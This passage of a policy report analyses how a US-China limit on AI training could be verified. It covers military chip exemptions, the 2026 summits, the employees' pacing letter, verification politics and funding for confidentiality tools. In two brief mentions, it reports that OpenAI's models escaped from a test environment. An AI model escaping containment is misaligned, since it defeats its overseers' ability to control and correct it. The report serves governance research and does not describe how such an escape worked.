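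### Counting chips that nobody may visit

Inspectors could enforce the cap without going near a military site if they knew the country's total number of chips accurately enough to subtract the declared ones. The count is far too rough for that, because a million or so chips worldwide may stay unexplained, far more than an allowance of 10,000. Harack and colleagues recommend that states track AI chips and chipmaking equipment more closely, which they could start doing before any agreement. A capped exemption would depend more on this tracking than on cryptography.

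Exempt chips also leave inspectors less margin for error, because they can be combined with hidden ones. Suppose 10,000 H100s are exempt and another 50,000 could be hidden undetected. The exempt chips alone could do only 3 per cent of the 10²⁷-operation run in 90 days, but all 60,000 together could do almost 19 per cent. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities, so exempting a few hundred chips would weaken their scheme very little.

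A larger exemption might be tolerable if the army's chips could not easily work together. Harack and colleagues discuss "fixed sets", in which chips stay in an arrangement that makes large training runs slow and expensive. The slow links between groups of 128 chips described earlier are one way to create such an arrangement without revealing what the chips compute. Harack and colleagues cite an estimate that such arrangements could make a forbidden run about 100 times as costly. If it also took 100 times as long, 320,000 exempt H100s could do only about 1 per cent of the 10²⁷-operation run in 90 days.

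However, somebody would have to inspect the wiring, so visitors would still need to enter the military site. Rewiring could also be difficult if negotiators later changed the threshold. If engineers learn to train models well over much slower links, the hundredfold penalty will shrink.

### What a cap would miss

An army can use a large model without training it. A company could train the model in a declared data centre, following all the rules, and give the army the weights. If each of the army's 10,000 chips produced 2,000 tokens a second, the rate assumed earlier, together they would produce 20 million, enough for 200,000 copies of the model each writing 100 tokens a second. Those copies could plan operations or search for weaknesses in foreign networks. Harack and colleagues warn that even a relatively small amount of use could be enough for dangerous work such as making a biological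 or cyber weapon.

The army could also adapt the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (each of the numbers that make up the model) for every token of data. Fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of military text would therefore take 6 × 10²⁰ operations. At the speed in the table, 10,000 H100s would finish in two and a half minutes. Real fine-tuning would be less efficient but would still fall far below any plausible cap. Harack and colleagues think fine-tuning is nearly impossible to govern fully once a model's weights have spread widely.

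The cap would not cover small military models either, such as those that steer drones, which adds to Harack and colleagues' doubts about verifying any rules on AI in weapons. It would also allow many small experiments with better training methods.

An agreement could still limit where models trained at exempt sites are run. Harack and colleagues suggest that declared data centres might run only models whose fingerprints inspectors recognised. A model that an army trained in secret could then run only on the army's own chips or on hidden ones, not on the much larger number in commercial data centres. Confidentiality tools would be useful because inspectors would have to check which models companies were running without seeing the weights or the customers' data. Keeping companies' models from the military would be much harder politically, because a government would have to deny its own armed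 forces the best models its companies had made.

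## Are governments held back by missing tools or by missing interest?

The United States and China discussed AI at three summits in 2026. Nothing they have announced requires either government to let the other check anything. Perhaps both would like to go further but don't know how to check each other's compliance. Or perhaps they don't want limits, and the difficulty of checking gives them an acceptable excuse to avoid them.

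### What the two governments agreed

China's foreign ministry confirmed that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). In September, at a meeting between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, US officials proposed a more specific purpose for the dialogue, with each country notifying the other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

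The leaders took up the idea in Washington on 24 September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government also promised further dialogue and said that AI must stay under human control, in an account quoted by Lonergan. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

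The fact sheet left open how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Lonergan points out that the September arrangements include no verification or enforcement, don't restrain AI development, and don't change the balance of AI power. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

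Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Reuters report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The official Chinese account of the 19 November meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the account does not mention military AI or any mechanism.

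Bessent described the most specific outcome on television the next day. He gives two versions of it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a minor raid would break the first version but not the second. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower and clearer agreement in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. More than a week after Shenzhen, neither government had explained how the new understanding would work, as Udinmwen reported in *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* (2026).

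No existing tool could check such a promise, since software inside weapons is among the hardest things to verify. If Bessent's account is right, the lack of verification did not stop the two leaders from making it. But generals have their own reasons for keeping a person in charge of a major attack, so neither side has much temptation to cheat. Verification matters more for a promise that a government would gain by breaking, such as a limit on training runs. The Shenzhen understanding is therefore consistent with either explanation, missing tools or missing interest.

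### Why they went no further

Trump's stated objection is to the limits themselves. On the day of the September summit he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took to mean that he would keep opposing guardrails. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* says he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. He accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). None of these reported remarks is about whether anyone could check China's compliance.

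Bessent's reasons, by contrast, concern competition with China. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). After Shenzhen he described the American lead as the best defence against Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Somebody who fears being overtaken could in principle welcome a reliable limit on the rival. Vice President Vance has a similar concern, as he doubts that China would pause if the United States did. Better tools might therefore ease the stated worries of some people in the administration, though the president has objected to limits on other grounds.

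The administration does not oppose every restriction. During the summer it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Washington could do this alone because the companies are American. The measures restricted who could use finished models but did not stop the companies from training new ones.

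Chip controls work in a similar way. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. These controls slow Chinese developers without slowing American ones, and Washington doesn't need Beijing's consent to impose them. Even if the US government had the leak-proof device, it would have to prefer limiting both countries to limiting China alone before it would agree to a joint limit. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind", which makes limiting China alone even more attractive.

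Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. If it is right about their reasons, perfect confidentiality tools would remove China's objection to exposing weights and training processes but would not give the United States an incentive to constrain its own industry.

The claim about China is the judgement of a London policy institute, and the Chinese government may disagree. In public, Xi has been more open to limits than Trump, calling for shared governance rules and technical standards at a Shanghai conference in July. But a country that is behind gives up less by asking for rules, a point Daley makes about mutual warning. China's latest five-year plan also calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and Beijing complains that American export controls hold back its companies. Xi's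 speeches do not show whether China would accept a limit that left it permanently second.

### A letter asking for the tools

The clearest statement that tools are missing is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. It prompted the Institute for Progress to define pacing. Nolan counted more than 1,200 signatories on 29 July, and the total later passed 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

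The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They wanted Washington's help mainly because AI systems might start designing their successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but would like to be able to have one later. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the signatories want a neutral party to confirm that rivals are slowing down too.

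This is evidence that missing tools hold back agreement, because it comes from people who would be bound by the limits. It's weaker evidence about confidentiality, because "technical and governance tools" also covers tests for dangerous abilities, rules about when to slow down, and an institution to apply them. A laboratory could lack all of these even with perfect cryptography.

An executive also risks little by supporting a slowdown that nobody can yet carry out, just as a government risks little by favouring a treaty that it calls unverifiable. But the signatories' request that Washington build the tools suggests that they are sincere, because the companies would come under pressure to use the tools if they worked.

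The letter is weaker evidence of what governments want. It came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, and two months later Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel. But the leaders had already agreed on the dialogue in May, and the channel needs none of the technical tools that the signatories asked for, so the timing alone doesn't show that each event led to the next.

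### Would finished tools change a leader's mind?

Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 researchers and representatives of companies, universities and nonprofits discussed this question. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, initiated the workshop. The participants mostly agreed that the first things to build were a trusted cluster and monitoring devices that work in existing data centres without relying on either side's chips. They disagreed about how much a tested, ready-to-install system would change political leaders' decisions.

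Those who expected verification to have a large effect argued that many supporters of faster development admit it is reckless, and usually defend it by saying that the other side will race anyway. Verification would address that defence directly. Those who expected a smaller effect thought that governments had weighed the risks and rewards and chosen speed for now. If so, being able to check a rival would not be enough to reverse that choice.

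The participants did agree that people see the race as inevitable partly because robust verification doesn't exist. But they had come to Berkeley to work on verification and had good reason to think it important, so their disagreement about its political effect is more informative than their agreement.

Both camps could be right about different governments. Katzke and Futerman's illustration of the race, in which each side chooses whether to hold back, helps to show why. A government gets R if both sides hold back, P if both race, T if it races alone, and S if only its rival races. It does better to hold back if its confidence that the rival will hold back exceeds

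(P − S) ÷ [(R − T) + (P − S)]

as long as R is larger than T. If T is larger than R, and being left behind is worse than racing, it does better to race whatever the rival does. In the table, R is 10 and P is 1. The first row uses Katzke and Futerman's figures, and the others change T or S, with numbers invented for this example.

| How the government sees the race | T | S | Confidence it needs in its rival |
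|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's figures | 2 | 0 | 11% |
| Winning alone is nearly as good as joint restraint | 9 | 0 | 50% |
| Winning alone is better than joint restraint | 12 | 0 | No confidence is enough |
| Losing would be very bad | 2 | −9 | 56% |
| Losing would be catastrophic | 2 | −99 | 93% |

A government that mainly fears losing needs better evidence as its fear grows, but good enough evidence will always persuade it. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China won belongs near the bottom row, and very reliable tools would be valuable to someone with that view. A government that would rather win than have both sides hold back belongs in the third row, and no tool would lead it to agree. Trump's wish to preserve American leadership could fit either case, since he may fear what China would do with the lead or want what the United States could do with it.

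Interest and tools are hard to separate because changing how a government values winning or losing also changes how good its tools need to be. A system that gave 60 per cent confidence would be more than enough for the government in the first row but useless to the one in the last. Engineers could improve the system for years without reaching the confidence a government requires, while a frightening accident could lower that requirement to what the system already provides. An accident could also raise the requirement if it convinced each government that losing the race would be even worse.

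### How much checking is enough?

Officials usually ask whether verification is "adequate". Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, argues that this is largely a political question, though it sounds technical. As Daley summarises the argument, scientists can establish how small an explosion an instrument detects, how often it gives a false alarm, and what evasion would cost, but not how much of the remaining risk a country should accept. Politicians decide that, as they did when they argued over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year in the test-ban talks.

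They can also exploit genuine uncertainty. One way to hide a nuclear test is to explode the bomb in a large underground cavity, which weakens the tremor. The physics was sound, but nobody knew how practical this would be. That depended on the local geology, on whether engineers could dig the cavity and contain the explosion, and on what other traces they would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest and insisted that any remaining chance of it was enough to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how difficult the method would be and what a cheat would risk if caught. Both sides used real science, but the science didn't determine how much risk of cheating to accept.

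Under a limit on training, politicians would similarly have to decide how large a hidden run the system must catch, how likely it must be to catch it, and how soon. Suppose a laboratory declares work totalling 10²⁶ operations, in records that each cover the same number of operations. A moderate official wants a 90 per cent chance of catching false records if they make up 1 per cent of the total. By the sampling formula used for data-centre records, that takes about 230 random checks. A stricter colleague wants a 99 per cent chance of catching false records that make up 0.1 per cent, which takes about 4,600. Both numbers are correct, but the stricter standard requires examining 20 times as many of the laboratory's records.

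Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to propose what legislators call killer amendments, demands that sound like improvements but are meant to defeat the whole bill. Some of these demands will address real flaws, which makes the tactic effective.

The tools still matter under Gallagher's argument. If no method can find a small hidden cluster, even a government that badly wants an agreement cannot settle on a standard that requires finding one. Coe and Vaynman's reply, that governments could have satisfied their hawks if inspections had exposed no secrets, also applies to the sampling example. With a leak-proof tool, 4,600 checks would reveal no more secrets than 230, so the laboratory could agree to the number the stricter official wants. That official could still raise concerns that the tool would not resolve, such as undeclared chips or a new training method that made the threshold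 obsolete.

### Daley's feedback loop

Gallagher's argument explains how politicians raise the standard, and Coe and Vaynman's explains why inspected states resist the access needed to meet it. Daley joins the two into a loop, in which solving one problem can make another worse:

1. The inspected government worries about what its rival could work out from the data, so it limits what it provides.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that nobody is cheating.
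3. Politicians, security officials and agencies whose approval the rival's leaders need point to this uncertainty and demand a higher standard.
4. Meeting the higher standard requires more access, which makes the inspected government more worried about spying.

A more capable monitor can reduce the chance of an agreement, because software that finds more signs of cheating also finds more secrets. Daley directs this argument at people who expect better sensors alone to solve the problem.

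The loop can end, depending on how strongly each government reacts to the other. Suppose, with invented numbers that aren't Daley's, that the inspected government withholds 50 other records for every 100 the rival demands, and the rival demands 80 more for every 100 withheld. An initial demand for 100 records then leads to further demands for 40, 16 and about 6, and the total settles at about 167. If the inspected government instead withholds 80 for every 100 demanded, and the rival demands 150 more for every 100 withheld, the further demands grow from 120 to 144 to 173, and the two governments never agree.

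Confidentiality tools would reduce the share that the inspected government withholds. In the second case, cutting it from 80 to 60 would be enough for the demands to settle eventually. Joint tests could reduce the other number by showing officials how much uncertainty a missing record really creates. Daley recommends both, and claims only that they would slow the loop.

Daley's account of how two willing governments could fail is plausible, but it rests on the history of nuclear arms control, and nobody has yet observed the loop in AI talks. Nothing Washington and Beijing have announced involves access to a data centre, so the 2026 talks can't confirm the account. Daley also assumes that the two governments share an interest in warning, so the account can't be used to judge whether they are willing. If they don't share that interest, a demand for better verification may be a polite refusal,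 and meeting it will lead to another demand.

### Observations that would tell them apart

Governments' public statements are poor evidence, because "we cannot verify it" is a convenient thing to say whether a government lacks the tools or the interest. Private papers are better, and the internal objections of American officials in 1984 and of the British Admiralty between the world wars are among the best evidence that some governments really feared exposure. Comparable papers about 2026 may stay closed for decades, so for now researchers have to rely on what governments do.

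An offer to freeze the most advanced training at each country's current level, with reliable checks, would help reveal what governments want. The freeze would preserve the American lead, so the United States should find it attractive if its only motive is fear of being overtaken. A refusal would suggest that it wants something only further development can bring, such as a larger lead or faster economic growth. The offer would be unattractive to China because it would keep China in second place. If China accepted, its interest in limits would clearly go beyond a wish to slow the leader. A Chinese refusal would reveal much less, because even a government that sincerely wanted limits might reject those terms.

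The governments could also take steps that need no new technology. They could publish a list of the incidents they will report through the channel and how quickly they will report them, or carry out the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected. If they do neither, missing cryptography would not explain it. They have an early opportunity in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. Agreement there on these steps would be only weak evidence that the governments would accept more demanding commitments, since sharing a test method is a much smaller concession than limiting a training run.

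A government that really is waiting for better tools should be able to say, before anybody builds them, what they must do: the size of training run they have to detect, the probability of detecting it and the time allowed. If engineers then met that standard, the government could still have good reason to raise it. A team might have found a new way to cheat and measured how often it worked, or developers might have learned to train the same model with a tenth of the computation. A new demand with no test or measurement behind it would look more like a killer amendment, meant to prevent an agreement.

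Spending on verification research is an ambiguous sign of a government's interest in an agreement. The research costs little compared with what governments spend on AI, and a government that saw the lack of tools as the main obstacle would probably fund some. But governments also fund research to put off decisions. It would be a stronger sign of interest if American and Chinese officials let their engineers attack each other's verification designs, because each side would be taking a small risk to find out whether an agreement could work.

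The most informative evidence may be whether an agreement comes before better tools. Chatham House expects that substantive AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, once politicians have more to lose from doing nothing than from cooperating. If an accident frightened both governments into accepting the human inspectors that AI Frontiers proposes, they would have reached an agreement without better tools. If they negotiated after the accident but failed because neither would open its laboratories, confidentiality would have been the obstacle. OpenAI's escaped models were a mild test of this in July. Alarm rose while the tools stayed much the same, and the leaders added an incident channel, but either the tools or a lack of interest may have kept them from going further.

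## How much verification research should go to confidentiality tools?

Funders of verification research have to choose what to fund before it is clear whether a lack of tools or a lack of interest held Washington and Beijing back. Funding has been small so far.

### A very small field

Barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, according to some optimistic measures cited by the Institute for Progress. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton (2026) counts only about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than a dozen projects, of which fewer than three have more than five full-time staff. Milton runs Amodo, which is building one of the pilots, and acknowledges an interest in the field getting more money.

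More people work on related problems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a meeting in May that drew over 100 researchers and engineers. The meeting's topics included company audits and commercial confidential computing, so fewer people are preparing for a treaty than attended.

Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical verification for international coordination, and perhaps as little as £5 million. The grants that Baker and colleagues list are on a similar scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $4.1 million in 2024 for research on flexHEGs, secure processors that monitor AI chips. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy said it expected to give $2 million to $10 million for mechanisms built into hardware, only some of them for verification. By comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has gathered £27 million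 for a single programme of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

Funders often choose between alignment research and verification research. Trager (2025) argues in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* that alignment research may achieve less than it seems to without verification. If someone finds a way to make AI safer at every level of performance, competing developers may use the gain to increase performance and end up no safer. They could more easily avoid this if each could verify that the others were also holding back.

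Hardware is expensive for a field this size. According to the Institute for Progress, one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a rack-scale system more than $3 million. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. Even by Milton's upper estimate, the field's total spending so far would buy about six of these rack-scale systems.

In October 2026 Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing to British AI safety research over five years. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, reports that it would come as access through Nvidia's cloud partners and that the parties had not yet agreed anything. Rented chips would be fine for experiments with recomputation software, but they are little use to an engineer who needs to open the server, splice a tap into its cables and try to break it.

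The problem is neglected partly because it is unusual. Security engineers can normally trust at least one of the chip's designer, its manufacturer and the cloud company. Baker and colleagues consider a state that could make all of these collude against the inspector, and several of the security experts they interviewed said this differed from the threats they usually study. As of early 2025, most of the problems on Baker and colleagues' list were getting little or no work.

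### What the Institute for Progress would build

No organisation is currently responsible for having verification tools ready if governments want them soon. The Institute for Progress proposes giving this job to an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium would decide what the tools have to verify and by when, make grants, and advise diplomats. Philanthropists could set it up alone, but the institute thinks rival companies may not cooperate closely unless the government leads.

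The institute concedes in a footnote that other governments might trust the tools less under American leadership, but it judges that speed matters more. That is probably right for a power meter, but less clearly so for a confidentiality tool, which is of little use to China if Chinese officials suspect that it leaks.

The consortium would gather donated hardware into testbeds, where engineers could tamper with and break components. It would also run prizes. Small prizes would suit problems with clear criteria for success, such as producing zero-knowledge proofs of AI work at an acceptable cost. An earlier industry-funded competition, the ZPrize, paid more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average gains ranged from 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold, and gains reached 150-fold in one category.

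Proving every step of the declared training run from the earlier examples would take its 100,000 chips about 80 years. If the ZPrize gains carried over to that task, an 11-fold speedup would cut the time to about seven years and a 150-fold speedup to about six months. That is still far too slow for a 29-day run, but a second 150-fold speedup would cut the time to little more than a day.

A larger competition would give each selected team a budget and a small cluster. The teams would run real AI work under mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated. The institute doubts that any competition could match what a major intelligence agency would try against a real treaty, so it wants those agencies to attack a later pilot data centre built to show that all the parts work together.

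The institute would keep that pilot separate from the building it wants for protecting model weights against hostile states, because some verification equipment gives attackers and disloyal employees another way in. RAND estimates that a proof-of-concept version of the secure building would cost $37 million to $50 million. Since equipment meant to make inspection safe can make a data centre less secure, there is reason to fund research on attacking confidentiality tools as well as building them.

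The institute also proposes research programmes at the National Science Foundation and at DARPA, the US defence research agency. It models the DARPA programme on Project Vela, through which DARPA's predecessor worked on verifying Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban. Vela is a good precedent for funding verification early, but not for spending the money on confidentiality tools, because its satellites and seismometers detected explosions from a distance.

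### Fourteen open problems

Baker and colleagues, writing for RAND, highlight 14 open problems in verification but do not sort them by purpose. This table does so to show how much of the unfinished work is about secrecy. The sorting is this report's own judgement, and several problems could reasonably go in a different category.

| Main purpose | Open problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping secrets | Openly vetted designs for confidential computing and other chip security; trusted clusters | 2 |
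| Both keeping secrets and getting reliable evidence | Checking that a chip matches its design; getting secure designs into leading chips; network taps; physical sensors; tamper-proof enclosures | 5 |
| Getting reliable evidence | Checking work through a chip's system software; analysing tapped traffic; spotting code and data made to fool a re-run; predicting a job's power use | 4 |
| Organising the work | Funding; pilot programmes; attack testing | 3 |

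Only two of the 14 problems are mainly about confidentiality, or seven if the second row counts too. These counts don't show how to divide a budget, because Baker and colleagues kept only problems that were hard, neglected, important and unlikely to produce easily abused technology. They treat writing good rules as a separate subject, and their list leaves out intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowing, so it lacks most of what an inspector would need to find hidden data centres.

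The count also understates how much difficulty secrecy causes. An expert who could read tapped traffic freely would follow up on anything odd, but a program sealed in a trusted cluster can run only the tests it was given in advance, so its designers must foresee how somebody might cheat. Even the four problems in the third row are therefore harder because the inspector isn't allowed to look at the data directly.

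Progress since then has been uneven. A review by Amodo, cited in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, found that the algorithms for recomputation had advanced significantly. But it graded the security of the machines that re-run the work, the installation of network taps, and physical security as not on track, and it found that nobody had started attack testing.

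Lucid Computing's project will spend 18 months on two servers with 16 chips between them. The company calls scaling to 100,000 chips an unsolved problem and says the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack". A funder who favours confidentiality tools would therefore probably do better to pay people to build, install and attack machines than to produce more designs.

### A rough model

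Let p be the chance that governments come to want an agreement, and q the chance that they could check it safely. If the two are independent, the chance of an agreement is p × q. Research that raises q by some amount then raises the chance of an agreement by p times that amount, so it is worth half as much if governments are half as likely to want an agreement.

Safe checking has several parts:

q = confidentiality × finding hidden sites × sound rules

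With invented values, q might be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. The table compares the effects of raising each factor by 0.1, first when q is the product of the factors and then when q equals the lowest factor.

| What improves by 0.1 | q if the factors multiply | q if the weakest link decides |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Confidentiality | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Finding hidden sites | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Sound rules | 0.225 | 0.5 |
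| Confidentiality and finding hidden sites | 0.288 | 0.6 |

When factors multiply, an improvement of a given size helps most when made to the lowest factor, and political interest (p) is one of those factors. If p is 0.2, the chance of an agreement starts at 4 per cent. Better confidentiality tools would raise it to 4.8 per cent, whereas increasing p to 0.3 would raise it to 6 per cent. Confidentiality would be the better target only if its value were lower than p.

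Cost can reverse that order. Engineers can roughly estimate the cost of a trusted cluster, but nobody knows what it would cost to make a president want a treaty. If $20 million, about what the field has spent so far, moved confidentiality from 0.5 to 0.6, it would add 0.8 percentage points to the chance of an agreement. That would be worth paying if an agreement were worth more than $2.5 billion, and anyone who takes the risks of advanced AI seriously would value one at well above that. Low political interest makes research on tools less valuable, but the research may still be worth funding.

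If verification is only as strong as its weakest part, the same $20 million achieves nothing unless somebody also improves the search for hidden sites. This model describes a signed agreement better, because a violator can choose where to cheat. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 30 per cent at hidden ones. A violator would choose a hidden site, so a tool that raised the detection rate at declared sites to 99 per cent would not deter anyone.

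Baker and colleagues note some exceptions. Hiding a data centre may cost so much that the cheat prefers the riskier declared site, or the cheat may commit a small violation at both sites. The multiplying model fits better before signing, when each unsolved problem gives officials another reason to refuse. Neither model describes the whole process, and a funder who believed only the first would spend too little on hidden sites.

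The two chances may also depend on each other. Some participants in the Berkeley workshop expected finished tools to change leaders' minds. If raising q from 0.2 to 0.24 also raised p from 0.2 to 0.22, the chance of an agreement would rise to about 5.3 per cent instead of 4.8. But if leaders have simply decided that they prefer speed, better tools will not change p.

### When the tool has to be ready

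Secure hardware may be worth working on now even if policy is the current obstacle to an agreement, because hardware can take years to develop, while a leader can change policy in a week.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year brings a 10 per cent chance of an accident serious enough to make both governments want an agreement, that their interest lasts two years, and that a tool takes four years to build. If engineers start now, there is a 57 per cent chance that at some point in the next ten years the tool will be ready while both governments want an agreement. If engineers wait for the first accident, the interest it creates will end two years before the tool is ready, so an agreement will depend on another accident, and the chance falls to 19 per cent.

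This is the main argument for funding tools while political interest is low, and it supports the early investment that Harack and colleagues recommend. But a funder who waits will know more about what an agreement has to check, and won't have paid for equipment that fits an obsolete chip.

Lead time is also an argument against the slowest tools. The Institute for Progress cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who expect AI to do all of their companies' research by 2028. If they are right, and governments react at once, a tool that is four years away will arrive about two years late.

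Cankaya's draft design responds to this worry. New AI chips take years to reach data centres, so the design relies on parts already on sale that engineers could fit to existing machines in weeks or months. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which costs roughly $3 billion at 2025 prices, those limits are $300 million and $30 million. Even the lower figure is more than the whole field has spent so far.

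Researchers disagree about how many designs to pursue. Amodo wants many teams to build their own, aiming for "radical optionality", so that governments have more than one plan available. Cankaya thinks tight deadlines call for strategic bets instead of keeping every option open, and believes the lack of a shared vision is holding the field back. Cankaya's view seems more practical while the field has about 15 engineers, because splitting them among five designs would leave three for each. The case for Amodo's view would be stronger if the field grew tenfold.

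Baker and colleagues suggest an order of work that would save money under either approach. Engineers would first build prototypes and pilots. World-class teams, such as those in intelligence agencies, would then attack them, and only the designs that withstood the attacks would go to manufacturers.

### What companies will pay for anyway

Public and charitable money does the most good where nobody else will pay. Businesses already buy confidential computing to protect their data on rented machines, and chipmakers have a commercial reason to improve it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current versions usually can't handle the most powerful models, whose weights are several terabytes. Companies that want to sell those models to banks and hospitals will probably work on this problem whether or not governments sign a treaty.

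Companies also have a reason to prove which model produced an answer. An auditor could confirm that the model in use is the one that passed the tests, and a developer could discover that an employee had tampered with the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as feasible with current methods, and Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype. Customers may want such proof too. According to Cankaya's account of the Berkeley workshop, they can check a supplier by running their own copy of the model if its weights are published, but not if the weights are secret.

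Commercial customers are unlikely to pay for defences against a government that owns the building and can give orders to the chip's manufacturer. They also care little about how many operations went into training a model, which an inspector would have to check for the declared training run. The Institute for Progress considers the most promising verification technologies too far from commercial use for industry to develop by itself. This suggests spending public money on what commercial tools would need to withstand a hostile state, such as trusted clusters, tamper-proof enclosures and attack tests, rather than on faster enclaves for ordinary customers.

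### Uses without a treaty

Some verification research would be valuable even if p were zero. The Institute for Progress suggests that AI companies could prove to one another that none of them trains models on dangerous virology data. Baker and colleagues think checking how exported chips are used might let governments replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules, so that American companies could sell more. Cankaya adds that verification could let a country use foreign data centres for critical services with less fear of tampering.

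These uses strengthen the case for research on confidentiality tools, since each involves checking something the owner wants to keep private. Finding hidden data centres also has another use, but mainly for intelligence agencies, which already have their own budgets.

Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Confidentiality tools reduce the risk of exposing information. They do less to prevent the concentration of power, because a government that can make every data centre report to it gains power over domestic companies even if the reports are brief. Checking only very large amounts of computing would help limit that power.

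Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, argue that verifiability can undermine accountability. Companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security as reasons to limit outsiders' access, and researchers have responded with cryptographic and statistical ways to check specific claims within those limits. A company could prove a narrow claim of its own choosing and then use the proof as a reason to refuse wider scrutiny. This risk is smaller for a treaty because the other government helps choose the claims. For domestic audits, a grant for confidentiality tools should probably come with some say over what the tools must prove.

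### The case for spending elsewhere

Diplomacy can make technical research more useful even before it produces an agreement. Lucid Computing describes its list of claims to verify as its best guess and asks laboratories and governments to challenge it. The Institute for Progress wants American and Chinese officials to hold talks on verification methods. Those talks could help, and could also cover whether each government or a third party should run the tools. A few meetings cost very little compared with a rack of chips, and could save engineers from building a tool that one side would never accept.

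The shortage of Chinese partners may be more serious than the shortage of hardware. Cankaya reports that participants in the Berkeley workshop thought the treaty verification community in mainland China was "essentially nonexistent". Shih and colleagues show that some Chinese scholars are interested, but a tool designed and tested only by Americans and Europeans would start at a disadvantage in Beijing. Paying for joint experiments might therefore raise confidence in a confidentiality tool more than improving its cryptography would.

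Governments could also test how much confidentiality they need. Milton recounts that the UK held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites between 1988 and 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. A government could do the same in a data centre this year, with its own security officials playing the foreign inspectors. If they learned little of value, existing procedures might be good enough for some agreements. If they learned valuable secrets, such as how to train the laboratory's next model, engineers would have a specific list of leaks to fix. Milton proposes running such experiments in Britain's new AI data centre zones and thinks a £10 million project would put the country in the lead.

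Intelligence agencies are best placed to fund the search for hidden sites because they have satellites, informants and access to customs records. Philanthropists can still help by paying researchers to trace chip sales.

Rule design could deserve more research effort than the model implies, because 0.8 was a generous score for sound rules. The limits on training runs in published proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. If sound rules scored only 0.3, q would fall to 0.075. Raising the rules score by 0.1 would then bring q to 0.10, while the same increase for confidentiality would bring it only to 0.09. Baker and colleagues regard work on safety tests and standards as a necessary complement to verification research.

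### How the assumptions divide the money

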